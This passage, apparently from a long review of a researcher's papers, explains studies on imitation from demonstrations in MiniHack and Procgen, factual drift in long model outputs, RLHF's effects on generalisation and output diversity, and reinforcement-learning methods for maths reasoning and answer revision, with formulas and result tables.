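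For the main test, the team trained the agent on 12 MiniHack tasks and tested it on four others. They split Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that the agent sees as pixels, the same way. The agent received up to seven demonstrations and generally did better with more. In MiniHack, the agent also beat a lookup table that repeats the expert's action in any situation found in the demonstrations, so it was doing more than copying. In Plunder, a Procgen game about firing at pirate ships, the lookup table did about as well as the agent.

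The demonstrations came from the same level the agent had to play, so it was following a walkthrough of a particular maze and coping with small deviations. That is much easier than learning a game's rules from a few examples and applying them in a maze it has never seen. The MiniHack tasks also needed only movement in eight directions, a small part of what NetHack requires.

To understand the failures, the researchers compared an agent's score on each task with how often it matched the expert in situations from the demonstration. In one task, a cue at the start of a corridor indicates which branch to take at the end, and the wrong branch leads to a trap. The agent followed its demonstration and scored well when there were two branches. With four, it still matched the expert most of the time but scored badly, because it could not undo a single error. When it had to cross streams of lava, it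 neither followed the demonstration nor scored well, and the researchers thought the task was too different from its training. Some successes did not come from in-context learning. The agent did well in large mazes while largely ignoring the demonstration, and it had trained on a smaller maze of the same kind.

### Correct facts first, wrong ones later

The last of the four papers, *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024), returns to plain text. It measures how language models asked for a long factual text tend to begin with correct statements and "drift" into false ones, a pattern others had noticed in passing. Hambro is the second of four authors. The paper gives his affiliation as Anthropic, with a footnote that he did the work at FAIR. It is a better source for his move than The Org's profile, because authors normally supply their own affiliations.

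The team had the 70-billion version of Llama 2 write 500 short biographies in the style of Wikipedia. A second model split each into single facts, about 44 on average, and an automatic check compared them with Wikipedia. Only 44.6 per cent were correct. To measure drift, the researchers looked for the point k that best divides a text into a correct beginning and a wrong remainder:

drift score = maxₖ ½ · (share of correct facts among the first k + share of wrong facts among the rest)

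A text scores 1 if all its correct facts come before its wrong ones. In the paper's example, the best split comes after eight facts. 88 per cent of the facts before it are correct and 78 per cent of those after it are wrong, which gives a score of 0.83. The average score over all the biographies was 0.78, and models from 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4 scored between 0.76 and 0.80.

This average is less impressive than it sounds because choosing the best split raises every score, even for a text with no order, which the paper treats as scoring 0.5. For example, a biography with 20 correct and 24 wrong facts in random order scores at least 0.78 if the first fact is correct and the split can fall after it. The team's shuffling test is better evidence. The team took the biographies that scored at least 0.75, about 40 per cent of them, and shuffled the facts in each 1,000 times. On average,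 fewer than 2 in 100 shuffles scored as high as the original. So the drift is real in a large minority of texts. It often starts early, with the best split falling within the first tenth of the facts in 37 per cent of the biographies.

If errors come late, cutting a text short should remove more errors than truths. The team tried several ways to do so.

| Method | Facts per biography | Correct (%) | Correct facts kept (%) |
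|---|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 43.9 | 44.6 | 100 |
| Stop at the true drift point | 10.0 | 81.7 | 41.8 |
| Stop when the end marker is among the 5 likeliest tokens | 14.5 | 58.0 | 42.7 |
| Stop when the model becomes inconsistent | 13.4 | 67.6 | 46.3 |

Stopping at the true drift point removed 92 per cent of the errors but also 58 per cent of the correct facts. It is only a benchmark, because finding that point requires knowing which facts are wrong. The consistency method has the model write three more biographies of the same person and checks whether each sentence has a close match in them. Facts the model has learned are more likely to recur than ones it makes up. The method worked better than the end-marker rule for texts of about the same length, but took more than ten times as much computing. Measures based on the model's token probabilities barely tracked accuracy.

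The researchers also had the model write five versions of each sentence and keep the most consistent one. This raised accuracy to 53.3 per cent with little loss of length, but took even more computation. On 5,000 general Wikipedia topics, this method improved every accuracy measure they used, whereas the end-marker rule improved two and worsened two. Stopping early is therefore best when a false statement does more harm than a missing one, as in medical advice.

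Finally, the team tried to correct a drifting model with Toolformer-style calls to a question-answering tool. One call per biography left accuracy at 43.9 per cent. Unlimited calls raised it to 54.4 per cent, but with only 19 facts per text, and 54 of the 500 biographies contained no facts. The model could not handle wrong answers from the tool, made many needless calls, and sometimes wrote paragraphs about the calls themselves. Its prompt contained just one example of a call, and it had not been fine-tuned for tool use, so the experiment is a poor test of Toolformer's training method.

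## Reinforcement learning applied to language models

Three of Hambro's last papers from Meta apply RL, the method behind his NetHack agents, to language models. One measures how RLHF changes a model's answers, and the other two are about improving models' reasoning on maths problems. He also co-wrote *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), led by Samvelyan, Raparthy and Andrei Lupu, on testing the safety of language models and making them more robust. Meta used this work on its Llama 3 models, according to Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024).

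### What the RLHF study compared

By 2023 RLHF was the usual way to turn a language model into a chatbot, but researchers knew little about what each of its stages contributed. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) examined the stages separately in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In the second, reward modelling, people compare pairs of answers, and a copy of the base model learns to give each answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores so that they predict the choices:

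P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

In the third stage, an RL algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the fine-tuned model to earn a high score. The full reward for answer y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · KL(π_RL(y | x) ‖ π_SFT(y | x))

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model. This penalty discourages the model from producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly. The team set β to 0.05.

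They also tested best-of-N sampling, which skips the third stage. The fine-tuned model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. If RLHF and best-of-N behave differently, the cause must be the RL training, since both use the reward model. Best-of-N is rarely practical because every reply takes 16 times as much computation to write.

The main base model was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. For summarisation, the team trained it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and on 64,000 human comparisons. For instruction following, they used models another group had trained from the same LLaMA model. They repeated the summarisation work with five sizes of OPT, an older Meta model family, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

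Hambro is fifth of the seven authors. According to the contributions statement, he "programmed earlier versions of the RLHF training code". Kirk led the project, ran most of the experiments and wrote much of the paper, and all the authors discussed the design.

### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

To test generalisation, the team gave the Reddit summarisers news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They tested the instruction models on two unfamiliar sets. AlpacaEval collects requests from several public datasets. Sequential Instructions, which the team generated for the study, contains requests that each combine several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. With OPT, they split the Reddit posts by length, sentiment or forum, then trained on one part and tested on the other.

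GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer. The researchers measured the win rate and the generalisation gap, which is how far the win rate falls on unfamiliar inputs.

| Test | Ranking by win rate | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

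RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on every test, whether or not the inputs were familiar. The evidence for the narrower claim that RLHF handles a change of input better comes mostly from Sequential Instructions. Direct comparisons on AlpacaEval add a little support, since RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 percentage points higher there than on familiar instructions.

GPT-4's judgements are a further weakness. In earlier comparisons, it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, 71.7 per cent of the time on Reddit and 65.5 per cent on news. But Kirk and colleagues also had people check 25 inputs from each summarisation set. On news, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference in 24 per cent of cases and the SFT summary in 8 per cent, whereas human raters preferred each model's summary in 30 per cent. The sample is far too small to overturn the result,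 but the difference is a reason to run a larger human test.

RL also does not guarantee good generalisation. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a failure by training a small model to answer half the time as "Alice", who solves questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. RL on the A questions made the model always answer as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The setup is artificial, but it shows that the outcome depends on what a model has learned before RL begins.

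### The loss of diversity

To measure diversity, the team sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. If D is a diversity score for a set of texts and Oᵢ is the set of summaries for post i, then

diversity for one prompt = (1/500) · Σᵢ D(Oᵢ)

diversity across prompts = D(the first summary from each Oᵢ)

They used three versions of D. One counts distinct phrases of one to five words, adjusted for length. Another compares meanings, using a network that turns sentences into vectors. The last uses a model that detects whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and it gives a higher score when there are more contradictions. These are the results for the largest OPT model:

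| Measure | One prompt: SFT | One prompt: RLHF | Across prompts: SFT | Across prompts: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct phrases | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score roughly 1/16, or 0.06, for distinct phrases, so after RLHF the model was writing nearly the same summary every time. LLaMA's outputs for a single prompt also became much less diverse on the first two measures, but not on the third.

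The evidence that RLHF reduces diversity across prompts is weaker. RLHF lowered it slightly in LLaMA, and Kirk and colleagues took this as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the prompt. The effect was absent in the largest OPT model.

Part of the explanation is in the mathematics of the reward. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the best possible policy under a reward with a KL penalty. In the notation used above, it is

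π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

With β at 0.05, small differences in score have a large effect on which summary is more likely. Scoring 0.1 higher than another summary multiplies a summary's odds relative to it by e² ≈ 7, and scoring 0.5 higher multiplies them by about 22,000.

The formula also implies that a larger β should preserve more variety. But when the team tried values from 0.01 to 1, higher penalties reduced diversity for a single prompt and generally made the summaries worse. The paper does not explain this result, which may arise because real training runs stop well short of the ideal policy.

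### Counting only good answers

Random text is extremely diverse and also useless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted variety only among acceptable answers. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs were the same if all their outputs matched. The score is

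number of distinct valid programs / 32

Models trained on preferences, especially by RL, produced more distinct valid programs than SFT models, even though a larger share of their valid programs were duplicates. Suppose that each model generates 32 programs. If 12 of the SFT model's programs run and 11 of those are distinct, it scores 11/32, or 0.34. If 28 of the RL model's programs run and 18 of those are distinct, it scores 18/32, or 0.56. Preference-tuned models also scored higher in creative writing, where another language model judged quality and similarity.

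This qualifies the 2023 finding but doesn't refute it. Someone who wants many working programs from a fixed number of attempts should probably choose the RL model. When nearly all the answers are acceptable, as with short summaries, filtering removes few of them and the rest are still repetitive. The bar for programs was also low, since they only had to run, not do anything useful.

### Diversity on checkable problems

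RLHF relies on a model's guess about human taste. In maths, software can check the final answer instead, so one might expect less pressure towards a single style. Researchers usually measure variety here by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that variety still falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, on the same set of problems for 20 rounds. Between the fifth round and the last, pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

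They attribute the fall to training on problems the model can already solve. The software makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimate of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. The argument is slightly too strong, because a problem with p = 0.01 will occasionally be solved in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 92 per cent. Still, an experiment supports the explanation, because pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests when the team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts.

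### Methods that preserve variety

Chen and colleagues turned this into a training method that estimates how much each problem could still add to what the model can solve, and trains more on the problems that could add the most. The method improved average pass@k over a wide range of k.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, introduces DARLING, a method that changes the reward itself. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier groups those that mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two scores 2/3 and the others score 1. DARLING multiplies this score by a quality score, so an answer must be both good and different from the others to earn a high reward.

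| Model | Distinct answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.28 | 31.9 |
| After ordinary RL | 2.08 | 48.7 |
| After DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.95 | 44.6 |
| After ordinary RL | 2.31 | 73.3 |
| After DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4 |

The larger model originally answered "Amazon" all four times it was asked for one shop that sells leather wallets. After training with DARLING, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy. The method also improved both pass@1 and pass@k on competition maths. So the trade-off that Kirk and colleagues found was at least partly due to the methods of the time, as they had suspected. However, both Llama models had already been preference-tuned, so the starting figures do not show how varied an untuned model's answers would be.

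A model's answers can vary in wording and ideas yet express the same opinions. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of value questions, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon favoured that side by default, and gradually became worse at arguing the other side even when told to. Both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF had this effect, so RL is not the only cause of narrowing. Fine-tuning preserves variety only if the example answers are varied. The researchers propose keeping a range of views by setting in advance how often each should appear, then maximising reward while holding the model close to that mix.

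### Training algorithms for reasoning

Hambro is the seventh of nine authors on *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. Havrilla and colleagues compared three algorithms on school-level word problems, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

In expert iteration, the model writes 96 solutions to each training problem. Software discards wrong and duplicate solutions, and the researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on the rest. They repeat the process with the improved model. PPO updates the model after each batch according to how much better or worse a solution turned out than expected. Return-conditioned RL labels each step of a solution as good or bad, trains the model on both kinds, and prompts it for good steps at test time.

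The scores below are for GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, after initial supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | First answer correct (%), 7B / 13B | Any of 96 correct (%), 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41 / 48 | 72 / 84 |
| Expert iteration | 48 / 53 | 80 / 88 |
| PPO | 44 / 51 | 77 / 85 |
| PPO with a learned reward model | 46 / 51 | 79 / 83 |
| Return-conditioned RL | 45 / 51 | 73 / 83 |

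Expert iteration, the simplest method, did best here. Without the initial fine-tuning, PPO was ahead by one point on GSM8K, but with the larger model, expert iteration scored 69 per cent on SVAMP, an easier set, and PPO scored 51. One reason may be that nothing in these problems is random. Imitating successful attempts works well in such settings, whereas PPO has more of an advantage when the same action can have different results.

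The team thought the main limit was exploration. All the methods ended up solving much the same problems, rewarding correct intermediate steps did not help, and training levelled off after surprisingly few attempts. RL was mainly making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The strongest evidence was that a 7-billion-parameter model with only half the usual supervised fine-tuning solved 76 per cent of problems at least once in 96 attempts, close to the 80 per cent for expert iteration.

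Pretraining gives a language model good first guesses, without which it could hardly find a correct solution by chance. An untrained NetHack agent lacks such guesses and almost never reaches a reward. But pretraining also keeps the language model close to familiar solutions, and Havrilla and colleagues concluded that better reasoning would require richer exploration.

In this study RL increased variety relative to supervised fine-tuning, which seems to contradict the RLHF study. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. Havrilla's team fine-tuned for four passes over a fixed set of solutions, long enough for the model to start memorising them, while Kirk's team fine-tuned its summarisation models for one pass. During RL, Havrilla's model also trained on new correct solutions it had generated.

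### When and where to revise an answer

A model that can't solve a problem on the first try might still be able to correct its own mistake. *GLoRe*, by Havrilla and colleagues, with Hambro as sixth of seven authors, splits the task of correction into deciding when to revise, where the error is and how to fix it.

An outcome reward model, trained to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, can identify when it needs correcting. It is less good at locating the mistake, because it predicts whether the particular model writing the solution will succeed. If that model usually fails at division, the prediction is low from the start of any division problem, before the model has made a mistake.

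The team therefore trained a stepwise outcome reward model. For each step of a solution, they had the model finish the problem eight times from that point, and labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. Suppose the steps so far are valid but the model finishes such problems only 30 per cent of the time. An accurate outcome model would predict 0.3, which is below the 0.5 threshold, and wrongly flag an error. With eight attempts, at least one will succeed 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁸), so the step will nearly always be labelled correct. The labelling requires only the final answers, with no human annotation.

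For the 13-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the new method raised accuracy in judging steps from 73 to 81 per cent. Its accuracy in judging final answers was lower, at 80 per cent compared with 85, so the team used both reward models.

They trained one system to make two kinds of revision. A global revision starts again from the question and the draft, while a local one continues from the first step flagged as wrong. Each fixed about 28 per cent of the wrong drafts, but often different ones, and together they could fix 41 per cent. Local revision suits errors near the end of a draft, and global revision can avoid a calculation the model is bad at by taking another route.

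The system gained little when it revised every draft, because it also made some correct answers wrong. In the final version, the outcome model chose among the draft and its two revisions, which raised accuracy from 53 to 65 per cent. Part of that gain came from having three candidates, but on GSM8K the method beat choosing among three fresh attempts by up to 9 percentage points. In the companion study, choosing among 96 fresh attempts had reached 71 per cent, so revision achieved much of the same gain with far fewer candidates.

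### Later reasoning models

Both papers used models well behind the best of their day, since GPT-4 scored 91 per cent on GSM8K. Researchers have since moved to much harder problems. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Chen and colleagues trained reached about 72 per cent on a set of competition problems, whereas Llama 2 at the same size had managed 48 per cent on school exercises. Some of the difference is due to Qwen's specialised pretraining. But RL with checkable rewards, the basic setup of both 2024 papers, has also become a central method for improving reasoning, which *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes.

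The limit on exploration has also turned out to be less firm than it looked in 2024. Chen and colleagues found that during ordinary RL, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Overall pass@256 did not show these gains because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

The separate reward models and revision system in *GLoRe* are more dated. *GLoRe* suggested that repeated revision could become a way to explore. Current reasoning models do something close to this within a single long answer, checking steps, abandoning a failing approach and trying another before giving a result.
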